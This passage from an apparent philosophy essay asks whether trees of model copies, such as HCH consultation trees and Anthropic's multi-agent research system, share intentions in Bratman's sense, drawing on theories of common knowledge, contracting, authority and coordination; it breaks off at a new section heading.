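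A one-shot tree resembles Ana and Ben's Monday in that each copy does its part without contact and hands over the result. But Ana and Ben worked out their plan together on Sunday, whereas the root divides the work without consulting the children. The tree is closer to a dinner for which Ana sends Ben a list of things to cook and doesn't tell him that she is cooking too.

Hugh could use his own Sunday to get closer to the planned dinner by resolving that his copies will always choose the cheapest option that does the job, so that their plans will tend to fit budgets they can't see. The three copies would return plans for 6,000, 13,000 and 5,000 euros, and the total of 24,000 would be within the limit even if the root never mentioned money. Each copy would remember why it adopted the rule, so in a sense each would intend that the plans fit.

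This is probably as close as siblings in a one-shot tree can come to intending that their plans mesh, and it isn't very close. The user gets the cheapest possible workshop, with 6,000 euros unspent. If the limit had been 20,000 euros, the copies would have sent the same three plans, and none would have noticed that the plans didn't fit.

The third feature, mutual support, may be easier for copies to meet because, according to Hoffman, Bratman weakens it to a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstance. The travel copy has no means of helping the meals copy, but people can be ready to help and never get the chance. In his later version, Bratman also mentions unusual cases in which someone intends the joint activity but isn't disposed to help, because he is sure the other person won't need it and thinks helping would be too burdensome. By contrast, a sibling copy of Hugh would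 probably be glad to help but doesn't know that there is anyone to help, which sounds more like general good nature than a commitment to particular partners.

The root can at least repair failures. If the venue copy reports that it can't find a room for 9,000 euros, the root can move 1,000 euros from the travel copy's share and ask a new copy to try again. This saves the job, but only after the first copy has finished.

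### Contractors and collaborators

Kate and Dan's dinner comes from a formal model of teamwork called SharedPlans, which Grosz and Kraus wrote as a specification for computer agents that can work with people and with each other. They claim that agents who meet it will have all three of Bratman's features. In their outline, a group has a collaborative plan when:

- its members all believe in some way of doing the job, which they call a recipe and which may be incomplete, and believe that the others believe in it too;
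- each member intends that the group do the job, and that the others succeed in their parts;
- individuals or smaller groups have plans for the parts.

The second requirement relies on a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be so. When Kate and Dan make a dessert, Dan intends to whip the egg whites and Kate intends that he be able to. Her intention leads her to leave the mixer free when he needs it and to help if the egg whites won't whip, but it doesn't lead her to work out how to whip them herself.

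People can do part of a job without being partners in it, and the model allows for this as "contracting out". Dan might pay his son five dollars to chop the onions for the lasagna. Write β for the task and γ for what the hirer does to get it done, which here is paying the money. A hirer with a complete plan for his own job contracts out β when he:

- believes that by doing γ he can get the contractor to do β;
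- intends to do γ, and has a full plan for it if it takes several steps;
- intends that the contractor be able to do β under whatever constraints apply.

Most of the demands fall on the hirer. The hirer's belief is true only if the contractor ends up intending to do β and having a way to do it that he can carry out. The contractor doesn't need a complete plan at the start. He also doesn't need to know what the onions are for, or to intend that the lasagna turn out well, since he is chopping them for five dollars. Grosz and Kraus say that the hirer's commitment has no counterpart on the contractor's side, and that contracting is not in itself collaborative.

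The venue copy fits this description well if γ is writing the question and β is answering it. If anything, the root does more than hire the copy, because the copy doesn't exist until the root asks for it. The hirer's last condition also explains what went wrong when the root gave every child 10,000 euros. That limit made the travel copy's task impossible, so whatever the root intended, it failed to ensure that its contractor could do the job.

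A collaborator can also take account of constraints nobody has told him about. In the model, parts of a job inherit the constraints of the whole, so if dinner has to be ready by seven, Dan has to plan his tomato sauce around that. Dan can do this because he knows about the dinner, but a child in a one-shot tree receives only the constraints its parent writes down.

The siblings don't meet the requirements for a collaborative plan. The travel copy doesn't know that the job consists of a room, travel and food, so it can't believe in that recipe or intend that the meals copy succeed. On this model, the Lisbon tree contains no shared plan. The root has an individual plan with three contracts, and the venue copy, one of its contractors, has an individual plan with two more.

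A contractor need not care about the result, as Dan's son may not care whether the lasagna is any good, but a child that follows Hugh's rule wants its asker to get what it needs. We could also treat the exchange itself as the joint activity, with a recipe both parties know, in which one asks and the other answers. Parent and child might then count as collaborators, but so would a customer and a baker who is fond of his customers. It seems better to call the child a contractor who cares about the client. The root's authority is a separate reason to hesitate to call them collaborators, since Bratman excludes a school trip led by a teacher for the same reason.

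### Sub-agents that did the same search

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system of hirers and contractors. A lead model plans how to research a user's question and writes instructions for several sub-agents. Each sub-agent searches in its own workspace and reports back, and the lead combines the reports or starts more sub-agents. When Anthropic published the account in June 2025, the lead had to wait for each set of sub-agents to finish and couldn't steer them while they worked. The sub-agents couldn't coordinate with each other either, so each round resembled a one-shot tree.

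The system, with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's own test of research questions. It also used more text. A single agent used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. If so, coordination may have had little to do with the improvement.

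In early versions, the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

These plans mesh by Bratman's definition, because two sub-agents can run the same search without getting in each other's way, and both searches can succeed. The definition doesn't rule out duplicated work or a part of the question that nobody covers. The *Shared Cooperative Activity* summary treats mesh as a stronger requirement that includes "positive coordination", but that goes beyond Bratman's 2014 wording. The sub-agents that duplicated work lacked mutual responsiveness, since a researcher who finds a colleague already working on the 2025 supply chains will normally look at something else. Leaving out part of the question breaks a different norm, Bratman's expectation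 that a group's plan specify adequate means in good time.

Copies are particularly likely to duplicate work. People with different backgrounds often take the same vague request in different directions. In ideal HCH each question has one answer, so three siblings that receive the same words will do the same work three times. Real models vary from one run to the next, which helps a little. Suppose a question has three aspects and each of three sub-agents picks one independently. If all the aspects are equally likely to be picked, the sub-agents will cover all three about 22 per cent of the time. If each sub-agent has an 80 per cent chance of picking the same favourite and a 10 per cent chance of picking each of the others, they will cover all three only about 5 per cent of the time.

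Anthropic dealt with the problem by teaching the lead to give each sub-agent an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. The root did much the same when it divided the budget. This makes the lead better at delegating, but the sub-agents still know nothing about each other. Anthropic doesn't report how often sub-agents duplicated work before or after the change, so its account is evidence that the failure happens but not of how common it is.

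The team successfully found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The lead split the work among sub-agents, while a single agent searching step by step failed. One company's directors have no bearing on another's, so the sub-agents' plans didn't conflict. Anthropic thought that multi-agent systems were, at the time, a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and that most coding offered fewer tasks that agents could do in parallel. The workshop is a small example of work with such dependencies, because the copies all spend from the same budget.

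## What the copies know about each other

The three workshop plans came to 33,000 euros partly because none of the children knew that the others were spending from the same budget. Bratman's last condition concerns what the participants know about each other. According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, his 2014 book still required common knowledge of the other conditions. In his later lecture, Bratman required only that those conditions be largely out in the open.

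### Two standards of openness

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge by levels. Write E when everyone in a group knows a fact, E² when everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge, written C, when every level holds:

C = E and E² and E³ and so on, without end.

The philosopher David Lewis gave a weaker definition of common knowledge in 1969. As Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019) explain in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, each of his levels requires only that everyone *has a reason to believe* the level below. People can have a reason to believe something without ever thinking of it, so Lewis's definition doesn't require anyone to have infinitely many thoughts.

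The economist Robert Aumann's 1976 definition replaces the levels with chains of situations that people can't tell apart. A chain starts at the actual situation, and each step goes to a situation that either Ana or Ben can't distinguish from the previous one. A fact is common knowledge between them if it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach. Halpern and Moses show that this definition is equivalent to the one that uses levels.

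Suppose an airline emails Ana and Ben that their flight has moved to eight o'clock, and both read the email. Both know the new time, so E holds. But Ana can't rule out that Ben hasn't opened the email, so she doesn't know that he knows the new time, and E² fails.

Bratman's later wording allows for gaps like this. Ana only has to be able to find out that Ben intends the trip, that his intention takes account of hers, and that it would lapse if hers did. Ben has to be able to find out the same about her. This involves a level or two of attitudes about attitudes, because Ben's intention refers to Ana's, but nobody has to check an endless series of them.

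### What every copy remembers

Halpern and Moses take from Clark and Marshall two ways a group can gain common knowledge. Its members can belong to the same community, the way all drivers know what a red light means, or they can be present together at an event such as a public announcement. For computers, the counterpart of community membership is information that somebody puts into each machine before it joins the system.

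Hugh's copies are an extreme case of this. Suppose somebody explains the tree to Hugh on Sunday, including that every call returns an answer. On Monday, each copy remembers the explanation and knows that every other copy remembers it too. Each copy also knows that the others know this, and so on at every level, because every copy can reason the same way about every other. Halpern and Moses state the rule that if everyone knows a fact whenever it holds, then it is common knowledge whenever it holds.

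Hugh's character and his policy about answering questions become common knowledge in the same way. The hotel copy knows that any copy that asks it a question means to use the answer, and that the asker knows the hotel copy wants to help. Ben might need years of friendship with Ana to be as sure of her intentions.

All this depends on somebody having told Hugh about the copies. Otherwise a copy would wake up with a question about hotel prices and no idea that other copies existed. Hugh also has to be right about himself. If he believes he always states his assumptions but skips them when tired, every copy will share this false belief and expect the others to share it. The copies could not discover the mistake by comparing their beliefs, because they would all agree.

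### What one question makes public

Nothing that Hugh remembers concerns Lisbon. What a parent and a child have in common about Lisbon comes from the question that one writes and the other reads. When the root sends the question about a room for 40 people, the levels build up as follows:

- Both copies know the text, since the root wrote it and the venue copy reads it.
- The root knows that the venue copy has the text, because calls never fail. The venue copy knows that whoever asked knows the text.
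- The venue copy knows that the root knows that the text arrived, because both remember that calls never fail.

The higher levels follow in the same way, except that the venue copy can't be sure a copy asked the question. A user could have typed it, and a user new to the system might wonder whether anyone had received it. If the venue copy can't rule out such a user, the text isn't common knowledge by Aumann's test, even though the root knows it arrived. The root could add that a copy is asking, but a user could type that too. This gap matters only on the strict definition, because on Bratman's later wording the question is out in the open.

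Parent and child can't have common knowledge of the answer even if the child knows who is asking. Halpern and Moses prove that when a fact becomes common knowledge, everyone in the group must come to know it at the same moment. The root is paused while the venue copy works and reads "6,000" only after the venue copy has ended, so there is no moment when both know the answer.

The venue copy never learns whether the root used its figure, asked another copy the same thing or gave up. The root doesn't know how the venue copy got the figure unless the reply explains it.

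### What the one-shot design hides

Copies in a one-shot tree have no common knowledge of the root's task, their siblings' work or each copy's place in the tree. Only the root knows that there are 30,000 euros to spend, so this fact fails even the first level of common knowledge, which requires that every copy know it.

Halpern and Moses say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. For example, if the travel copy and the meals copy each budget for breakfast, they have distributed knowledge that the workshop is paying for it twice, although neither copy knows this.

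Roy and Schwenkenbecher describe people who are nearly as isolated from each other. A forewoman, Claire, contacts two painters, Ann and Bob, separately. She gives each some tasks and tells each that they belong to a team, that she has told the others the same, and that she will coordinate. Ann and Bob can't talk to each other. Claire collects their reports and sends new instructions until they have painted the house.

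Ann and Bob never have common knowledge that they are a team. Claire told Ann that Bob has heard about the team, but she didn't say that she had told Bob about Ann, so Ann can't tell whether Bob knows that Ann knows. Roy and Schwenkenbecher still find it uncontroversial that the three can share an intention to paint the house, because Claire's work lets their intentions play the roles that Bratman gives to shared intention. They conclude that common knowledge may help people share an intention without being part of what sharing one is. They then replace common knowledge with a weaker condition, "pooled knowledge".

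The root in the Lisbon tree resembles Claire, except that it tells the children nothing about a team and never sends them a second instruction. It could easily add Claire's three statements to each question. Hugh's copies might then do better than Ann and Bob, because Hugh could decide on Sunday that any copy that includes the statements in one question will include them in all its questions. A child that read them would know that its siblings had read them too, and that they could work out the same about it. But it still wouldn't know what they were planning.

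### Calls that can fail

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about two generals to show how unreliable messages prevent common knowledge. The generals are camped on two hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack until he hears back. B confirms, but he knows that A is waiting for the confirmation, so he won't attack until he hears that it arrived. Each further confirmation raises the same problem, and no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works with the fewest possible deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the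 sender might attack alone. So the plan works without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that no plan works with fewer deliveries.

Their general result covers any system that meets two conditions:

- At any time, it is possible that no more messages will ever arrive.
- A participant who has received nothing for a while can't rule out that nobody else has received anything in that time either.

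In such a system, messages can't create common knowledge. Anything that is common knowledge after an exchange of messages would also have been common knowledge if none had arrived. The participants may still have common knowledge from earlier, or from a clock they can all see.

Calls to a real language model sometimes fail, so the root's question might not reach the venue copy. When the answer "6,000" arrives, the root learns that the venue copy had the question. But the venue copy never learns that its answer arrived, and neither can send another message. Each message adds at most one level, so the exchange can add at most two.

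In ideal HCH the first of the two conditions fails. M(Q) exists for every question Q, so a call can't go unanswered, and Hugh's copies can know this. Halpern and Moses also show that if everyone knows exactly how long a message takes to arrive, the message becomes common knowledge once that time has passed. In ideal HCH a call takes no time from the asker's point of view.

Uncertainty about the delay is enough to prevent common knowledge that a message has arrived. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one minute, and the sender can't tell which. The sender has to wait a minute to be sure that it has arrived. The receiver doesn't know when that minute began, so it has to wait a minute after the message arrives to be sure that the sender's minute is over. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another minute, and the series never ends. If both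 have the same clock and the sender writes the time on the message, the problem disappears.

Halpern and Moses point out that real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking they can't gain common knowledge of anything new. The same is true of people, who never grasp an announcement at exactly the same instant. People coordinate anyway, because they rarely need to act at precisely the same time, and they can safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing that happens will ever show that they lack it. Ana and Ben at the airport would also fail the strict condition, which is a good reason to relax it, as Bratman does.

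Failed calls also do less harm to the root than to the generals. If an answer doesn't arrive, the root can ask again.

### When the copies are only roughly like Hugh

Christiano's post on HCH also describes versions that someone could build. In one, which he writes as HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P replaces the perfect imitation. Each answer is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting the same system.

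Even if every call in such a tree arrives, the copies' common past is no longer reliable, because P may occasionally produce a copy that misreads the question or ignores Hugh's policy. The root can then be fairly confident that the venue copy wants to help, but it doesn't know this, so strict common knowledge of the venue copy's character fails at the first level.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) develops a graded notion for cases like this, which economists call common p-belief. For a given probability p, such as 95 per cent, an event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with at least probability p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with at least probability p. It follows that everyone believes the fact with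 at least probability p, everyone believes with at least probability p that everyone does so, and so on at every level.

Suppose P produces a faithful copy of Hugh 95 per cent of the time, that the root knows this, and that a faithful copy can tell that it is one. The root asks the venue question and gets a faithful copy. The levels are then:

- The root is 95 per cent sure that the child is faithful, and the child is certain of it.
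- The child is certain that the root is 95 per cent sure. The root is 95 per cent sure that the child is certain.
- The root is 95 per cent sure that the child is certain that the root is 95 per cent sure.

The confidence doesn't fall from one level of belief to the next. Whenever the child is faithful, both copies give that at least 95 per cent probability, which makes it a 95-per-cent-evident event. The child's faithfulness is therefore common 95 per cent belief, although the root never knows that the child is faithful.

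This can be enough to act on. Suppose General A's message gets through 95 per cent of the time, and B attacks whenever he receives it. A should attack too, unless losing alone is more than 19 times as bad as winning together is good.

A copy's confidence that all the others are faithful falls as the group grows. If P's errors are independent, a faithful copy in the Lisbon tree can be about 77 per cent sure (0.95⁵) that the other five are all faithful. In Ought's tree of 10,101 workers, it would be practically certain that some are not. For it to be 95 per cent sure of all the others there, P would have to make an error only about once in 200,000 copies. Errors by a single algorithm probably come in clusters, which would make it more likely that every copy is faithful, but would also mean that many answers were spoiled at once when errors occurred. A parent usually needs to trust only the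 few copies it asks, and the size of the tree doesn't affect its confidence in any one of them.

### Whether language models track what a partner knows

To write a good question, a parent has to notice what the child doesn't know. Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models can do this.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play a game for two players who can't communicate. Each player has a profession, and both see the same four words and try to pick the same one. For a surgeon and a chef, the words might be "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "house". Both players learn from the prompts who knows whose profession, much as Hugh's copies learn from the Sunday explanation how the tree works.

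If both players know both professions, the sensible choice is "knife", which suits both. If only the surgeon knows both, the chef's best choice is "oven", and the surgeon should see this and choose it too. If each knows only their own profession, both should choose "house".

When one player knew more than the other, most models agreed on the sensible word only about 20 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 16 if both players chose at random. The usual mistake was for the better-informed player to choose a word its partner had no reason to pick. Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly everything right in this version and in the one where both players knew both professions, but it struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless prompted to think about what its partner knew. The study used only ten sets of words, and most of the models were fairly small, so it is weak evidence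 about the strongest models from other companies.

The root is in the surgeon's position because it knows about the budget and the other questions, and the venue copy doesn't. In the early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead model's instructions to its sub-agents were perhaps too short for the same reason. The lead knew how it meant to divide the topic and may have written as if the sub-agents knew too.

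*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stronger models use what they infer about others. In one task, five people share their calendars, and then some of them learn that an appointment can't move. The model reads the whole story, states what each person believes, and separately draws up the meeting plan that would look best to one of them. On matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 got every person's beliefs right but drew up the best plan only 67.9 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did well at both. So a model can correctly identify what its partner believes and still fail to plan accordingly. These models had also read the whole story, whereas a parent in a one-shot tree never sees its child at work.

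Models also seem to follow what a partner writes better than the thinking behind it. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes negotiations between 160 pairs of agents. An agent correctly predicted its partner's stated beliefs about it 72.5 per cent of the time, but those beliefs were true only 51.2 per cent of the time. Similarly, a parent reading "6,000" has the child's text but can only guess at the assumptions that produced it.

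Copies of one model have an advantage here, though it may have little to do with tracking what a partner knows. According to *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Hayler and colleagues found that frontier agents coordinate well with copies of their own model in minimal games, but poorly with other models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in such games often use a light that is on to mean "cat", because they assume that "cat" goes before "dog" and "on" before "off". They then explain their choice as the only natural one. An agent that thinks this way succeeds with a partner that shares its habits, but may not understand other partners. Hugh's copies could coordinate in the same way, each doing what seems obvious without considering what the others know.

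### Whether the condition is needed

Bratman's 2014 book gives a reason for requiring common knowledge. People who share an intention normally plan together how to carry it out, which involves thinking about that intention. Ana suggests a morning flight because she takes it as settled between them that they are going. Bratman wants his construction to include something that supports such thinking.

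A parent and child do a little joint planning. The root's question is a step in carrying out the task, the child fills in the details, and the question and their common past give them enough information to do this. Siblings don't plan anything together, so they have no joint planning for common knowledge to support. But planning together is one of the things a shared intention is for, so if we excuse siblings from the common knowledge condition for that reason, we admit that they lack part of what the condition was meant to support.

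Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, argues that reductionists like Bratman, who explain acting together by the attitudes of individuals, should drop the common knowledge condition. He criticizes most of them for taking it for granted. He argues that people without common knowledge can still be jointly responsible for what they do and can treat each other as partners, not mere tools. He also rejects three arguments for the condition, including one that he finds intuitively compelling but says rests on premises a reductionist can't accept.

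If Blomberg is right, the venue copy can be the root's partner without knowing what happened to its answer. Whether the root treats it as a partner depends on whether the root wants the copy's own judgement to guide the answer, as when it leaves the copy to work out what kind of room is suitable. The two could also be jointly responsible for a wrong figure, even though the copy never learns that the root used it.

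Blomberg's argument is much less help in the siblings' case. Even without the common knowledge requirement, their intentions don't interlock, because each sibling would at least need to know it had a partner.

Dropping the condition also creates a problem for Bratman, because one version of his reply to Velleman relies on Ana and Ben having common knowledge that their intentions depend on each other. Without it, he needs another explanation of how Ana can settle what both of them will do. His later lecture suggests one, which requires only that Ana be "sufficiently confident" that Ben will keep his intention if she keeps hers. Hugh's copies have good reason to be confident in each other's character. But a child that has sent its answer no longer has an intention to keep, so the root can't be confident that the child will keep it.

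## Whether a tree could share an intention without meeting Bratman's conditions

Bratman allows that mechanisms other than his conditions could fill the roles of a shared intention, so a tree that misses several of the conditions may still share an intention. Those roles are to coordinate what people do, to coordinate their plans, and to give them a framework for bargaining. We can check directly whether anything in the workshop tree fills these roles.

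### The three jobs in the workshop tree

In the version where the root gives each child a share of the 30,000 euros, one child finds a room, another arranges the travel and a third plans the food. Their actions fit together because of the questions the root chose to ask. If the root had forgotten about food, the other two children would have answered just as well, and nobody would have arranged meals for the 40 people going to Lisbon. When two friends cook dinner together, by contrast, either of them can notice that nobody has bought the onions.

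The root also coordinates the children's plans, through the limits it sets.

The siblings can't talk to each other, so there is no bargaining between them to frame. The root settles any conflict alone or with a fresh copy. Shapiro (2011) argues in *Massively Shared Agency* that a group can do without bargaining. It often takes a lot of effort, and he thinks an easier way of settling conflicts, such as deferring to one member, should be enough.

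If he is right, the root's own plan does all three jobs in the tree. Suppose the root had three price lists instead of three children. Its plan would make the choices fit just as well, but nobody would say that the root shared an intention with its price lists. So whether an intention is shared also depends on whose states do these jobs.

In Bratman's construction, the norms of planning put pressure on every member to help the joint activity along, but in the tree only the root is under pressure to make the whole budget work. However, in slides for a June lecture, Bratman (2014) suggests that a group's plans may only have to be consistent and coherent, and that the members perhaps needn't accept a norm requiring this. The children's plans are consistent and coherent in this sense, since together they cost 28,300 euros.

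### Agents who don't plan ahead

Bratman's mechanism requires agents who plan ahead. To find out what agents without long-range plans could do together, Asarnow imagines a series of creatures, each with a little more in its mind than the last. J is again a neutral description of what two of them do.

1. Creature 1 has beliefs and desires, but no desires about what others do. At best, each of the two truly believes that both are doing J, and each most wants to do its own part given that the other is doing its part. Two prisoners who betray each other can be in this position, and they aren't acting together.
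2. Creature 2 also has desires about what others do. Each can want both of them to do J, and want each to do it if and only if the other does. It may then coax its partner or clear an obstacle out of the way.
3. Creature 3 has beliefs and desires about other creatures' minds. It can want its partner to take part because the partner wants to, which rules out the car boot. It can want to respond to its partner's wishes, and can want neither of them to do anything that clashes with what the other most wants. All this can be common true belief, meaning that each truly believes it, truly believes that the other does, and so on, even if the beliefs fall short of knowledge.

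Suppose two Creature 3s with all these desires are walking down Fifth Avenue. The desires coordinate their steps and help them settle disagreements. But the creatures can't plan ahead together, for example to hold a party.

Asarnow thinks creatures that don't plan can still share agency. He cites a case of Bratman's in which two people spot each other at 65th Street, chat as they walk, and part at 59th. Bratman says they briefly share an intention to walk together, yet neither needs to be ready to plan anything further with the other. Asarnow concludes that if a brief, spontaneous walk between planners counts as shared agency, so does the same walk between creatures that don't plan. He calls this the parity thesis.

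A creature may want to help its partner and still not do it, because desires don't commit anyone to acting. Asarnow therefore limits the thesis to "success cases", in which the creatures keep the relevant desires throughout and act on them. He thinks this is fair because Bratman also requires that people's intentions actually depend on each other, not just that people want them to.

One objection is that the creatures' cooperation is precarious. They happen to keep wanting the same thing, but nothing about desires in general makes them last. Unlike a planner who drops an intention for no reason, a creature that wanders off halfway isn't irrational.

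Asarnow is tempted to reply simply that planners are often irrational too, and can still go for walks together. But he also describes a Creature 4, which has volitions (decisions to act now or very soon) as well as everything Creature 3 has. Two such creatures act together when:

- each truly believes that both are doing J;
- each decides that both will do J, partly by way of their volitions to do it, and that each will do it if and only if the other does so by way of its own volition;
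- each decides that what it does will go on responding to the other's volitions and actions;
- each decides that neither will do anything incompatible with what the other decides;
- all of this is common true belief.

Volitions normally lead to action, so it is no accident when these creatures keep walking. As long as they still want the walk, it would be irrational to give it up, and it would usually be irrational to decide not to help a partner that needs it. Their cooperation is therefore fairly steady, and they are open to criticism if they spoil it, although they have no plans beyond the next few minutes.

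This seems a good answer to the objection. Someone could still insist that acting together always includes a readiness to plan together, but they would then have to exclude Bratman's pair on Fifth Avenue too. Asarnow is less concerned about this because he doubts that "shared agency" names a single thing. He thinks there are many kinds of sophisticated cooperation, some with joint planning and some without.

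### What still stops the copies

Walking six blocks of Fifth Avenue takes about six minutes, less than half a copy's life. So if Asarnow is right, copies live long enough to act together.

Even so, the travel copy and the meals copy don't qualify. Each would have to believe that both are doing J, but neither knows that the other exists, whereas two prisoners who betray each other at least know about each other.

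Suppose the travel copy guesses that another copy is planning the food, and the meals copy guesses that another copy is arranging the travel. Both are right, and Asarnow requires only true belief. Since they are copies of one man, each can also guess that the other has made a similar guess, and so on. (Asarnow adds that common true belief may not even be necessary, just as Blomberg argues that common knowledge isn't.) But each would also have to decide to keep responding to what the other does. The travel copy knows that it will never see anything the meals copy does, so it can't sensibly decide to respond to it.

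The root and the venue copy come closer to sharing an intention. The venue copy can't be certain that a copy asked its question, but if it assumes so, it is right. It can decide to stay within the root's 9,000-euro limit, and each of them adjusts once to the other. It is hard to say whether one adjustment is enough, since two people walking together adjust at every kerb. The venue copy also can't stop if the root stops.

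These failures come from what the copies can't see, and how long the copies last makes little difference. If the travel copy had a month, but still only one question and one answer, it would find cheaper flights but know no more about the meals copy than before. Two strangers who can see each other, however, might meet all of Asarnow's conditions within a minute.

Asarnow suggests that great apes may fail to act together because they lack either the desire that others take part or desires about what goes on in others' minds. Hugh's copies have both because Hugh does.

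### A captain for the boat

Bratman's slides describe his subject as "Duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors". That excludes a tree, because the parent decides what its child works on. Shapiro thinks that, with small changes, Bratman's theory can account for authority.

He imagines friends about to sail from New York to Nova Scotia. On their last trip they failed to coordinate in storms and wasted time deciding whether to stop in Maine, so this time they make one of themselves captain. The second trip seems just as much a joint activity as the first. The captain still intends everybody's plans to mesh, and unlike the crew, she can give orders to make them mesh.

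On Shapiro's definition, one person has authority over another within a joint activity when:

- the first intends the second to adopt the content of her orders as subplans, and to revise his other subplans to fit them;
- the second intends to do so;
- both of these things are common knowledge.

This authority rests on the ordinary norms of planning. A sailor who intends to follow the captain's orders but ignores one is acting against his own intention, even if the captain is incompetent. Shapiro drops Bratman's requirement that all participants respond to one another's actions, because a crew may watch the captain instead of each other.

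The root and the venue copy fit this definition well, except for the common knowledge condition. The root intends the venue copy to adopt the limit of 9,000 euros, and the venue copy intends to work within whatever limits its asker sets. So the root's authority doesn't by itself stop them from sharing an intention.

But the friends were sailing together before they had a captain, and Shapiro's account of joint activity under authority starts from a joint activity of Bratman's kind. The copies have no such activity to start from. Hugh's decision on Sunday to answer what an asker needs is a little like the friends' choice of a captain, except that Hugh made it alone.

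### Painters who don't care about the house

Shapiro thinks Bratman's theory fails for large organisations, because many of their members don't care whether the organisation succeeds. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie 1,000 dollars each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off a house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care because he will get his money anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. If he had, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or tried to change Charlie's mind. Yet Shapiro says that if Charlie does stay and finish, the two of them will have intentionally painted the house together.

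Abel's plan coordinates what the painters do, keeps their plans from clashing and settles any conflicts. Shapiro concludes that a group can act together when something does these jobs, whether or not its members share an intention. By that standard the workshop tree may well act together, but that leaves open whether it shares an intention.

Shapiro relies on shared plans instead of shared intention. A group acts together when it has a shared plan, each member intentionally follows her part, and the members settle conflicts peacefully and openly. All this has to be common knowledge, and the result has to come about because of the plan and because the members follow it. A plan is shared if somebody designed it, at least in part, so that the members could do the activity together, and if each member accepts it.

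Accepting a plan includes letting the others do their parts. Members needn't know what those parts are, and only need to be able to find out about the parts that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with.

The root designed its questions so that the answers would combine into a plan for a workshop, and each child follows its part on purpose. A child can't find anything out, but this may matter little if its question includes what it needs. When the root mentioned no money, the limit of 30,000 euros concerned all three children and none could have discovered it. When each question includes a share of the budget, the travel copy has what it needs, and it will never deal with the meals copy, so it arguably meets this requirement. The remaining obstacle is common knowledge, because a child can't rule out that it is working alone and that there is no group to have a plan.

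Grosz and Kraus would call a child copy a contractor, and Shapiro's painters are contractors too. But Baker, one of the painters, knows about the house and doesn't care what happens to it, whereas the meals copy would care about the workshop if anyone mentioned it.

### The tree as a single agent

Bratman later wrote about larger groups in his 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency*. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, reports that Bratman, roughly speaking, explains small informal groups through their members' intentions but treats institutions as agents in their own right. If a tree is like an institution, the intention to answer the user could belong to the tree, and a child, like an employee, wouldn't need to have it.

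A standard reason to believe in group agents is that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case based on Philip Pettit's work. Three colleagues will take the train from an airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails on just one count, a different one for each colleague, so each would vote against taking it. But on every count, two of the three think the train passes. If the group votes on each count and then draws the conclusion, it takes the train.

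A consultation tree doesn't have this gap, because its answer is also the root's answer. If the root put all three counts to three children and went by the majorities, it might reach a conclusion that none of the children holds, but the root itself would hold it. The case is less clear when the root passes on an answer too difficult for it to follow, though it presumably believes the answer on trust. So there is less reason to think that a tree has a mind of its own than to think that a committee does.

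### Taking over the root's intention

On Shapiro's account, a child that follows its parent's question acts on its own intention to comply. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, thinks one person can act on another's intention more directly.

People normally act on their own earlier decisions without deciding again, and Roth argues that one person can act on another's decision in the same way. Suppose Lisa intends me to go to the shop and tells me so, and I just go. I intend to go, but I haven't weighed the reasons and decided for myself. I am carrying out Lisa's intention, and if someone asks what the shopping is for, I may have to refer them to her.

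This fits the venue copy better than anything in Bratman or Shapiro. The copy prices a room in Lisbon without considering whether it is worth pricing, and only the root could explain what the room is for.

For this, Roth requires that Lisa communicate her intention, that she have the authority to settle what I do, and that I be entitled to rely on her judgement. One way to give her that authority is to agree to it, but I have to agree before I hear what she wants. If I agree only after hearing it, I am making my own decision.

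Hugh can agree on Sunday, before any question exists. He also has reason to trust his askers' judgement, since they are copies of him, though he has less reason if a stranger typed the question. He needn't know which copy is asking, because Roth allows that a person can take commands over a special telephone line without knowing who his superior is.

For Roth, this relation commits both people. If the venue copy ignores its question, it lets the root down. The root can also let a child down, because the child relies on the root's judgement about what to do. The root did this when it limited the travel copy to 10,000 euros, which made the job impossible. Roth doesn't require the two to have equal authority, so on his view a parent and child can act together.

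But a child can take over only an intention communicated to it. The root intends the venue copy to price a room and the user to get a good answer about the workshop, but it communicates only the first intention to the venue copy. The travel and meals copies take over no intentions from each other.

### What Gilbert and Searle require

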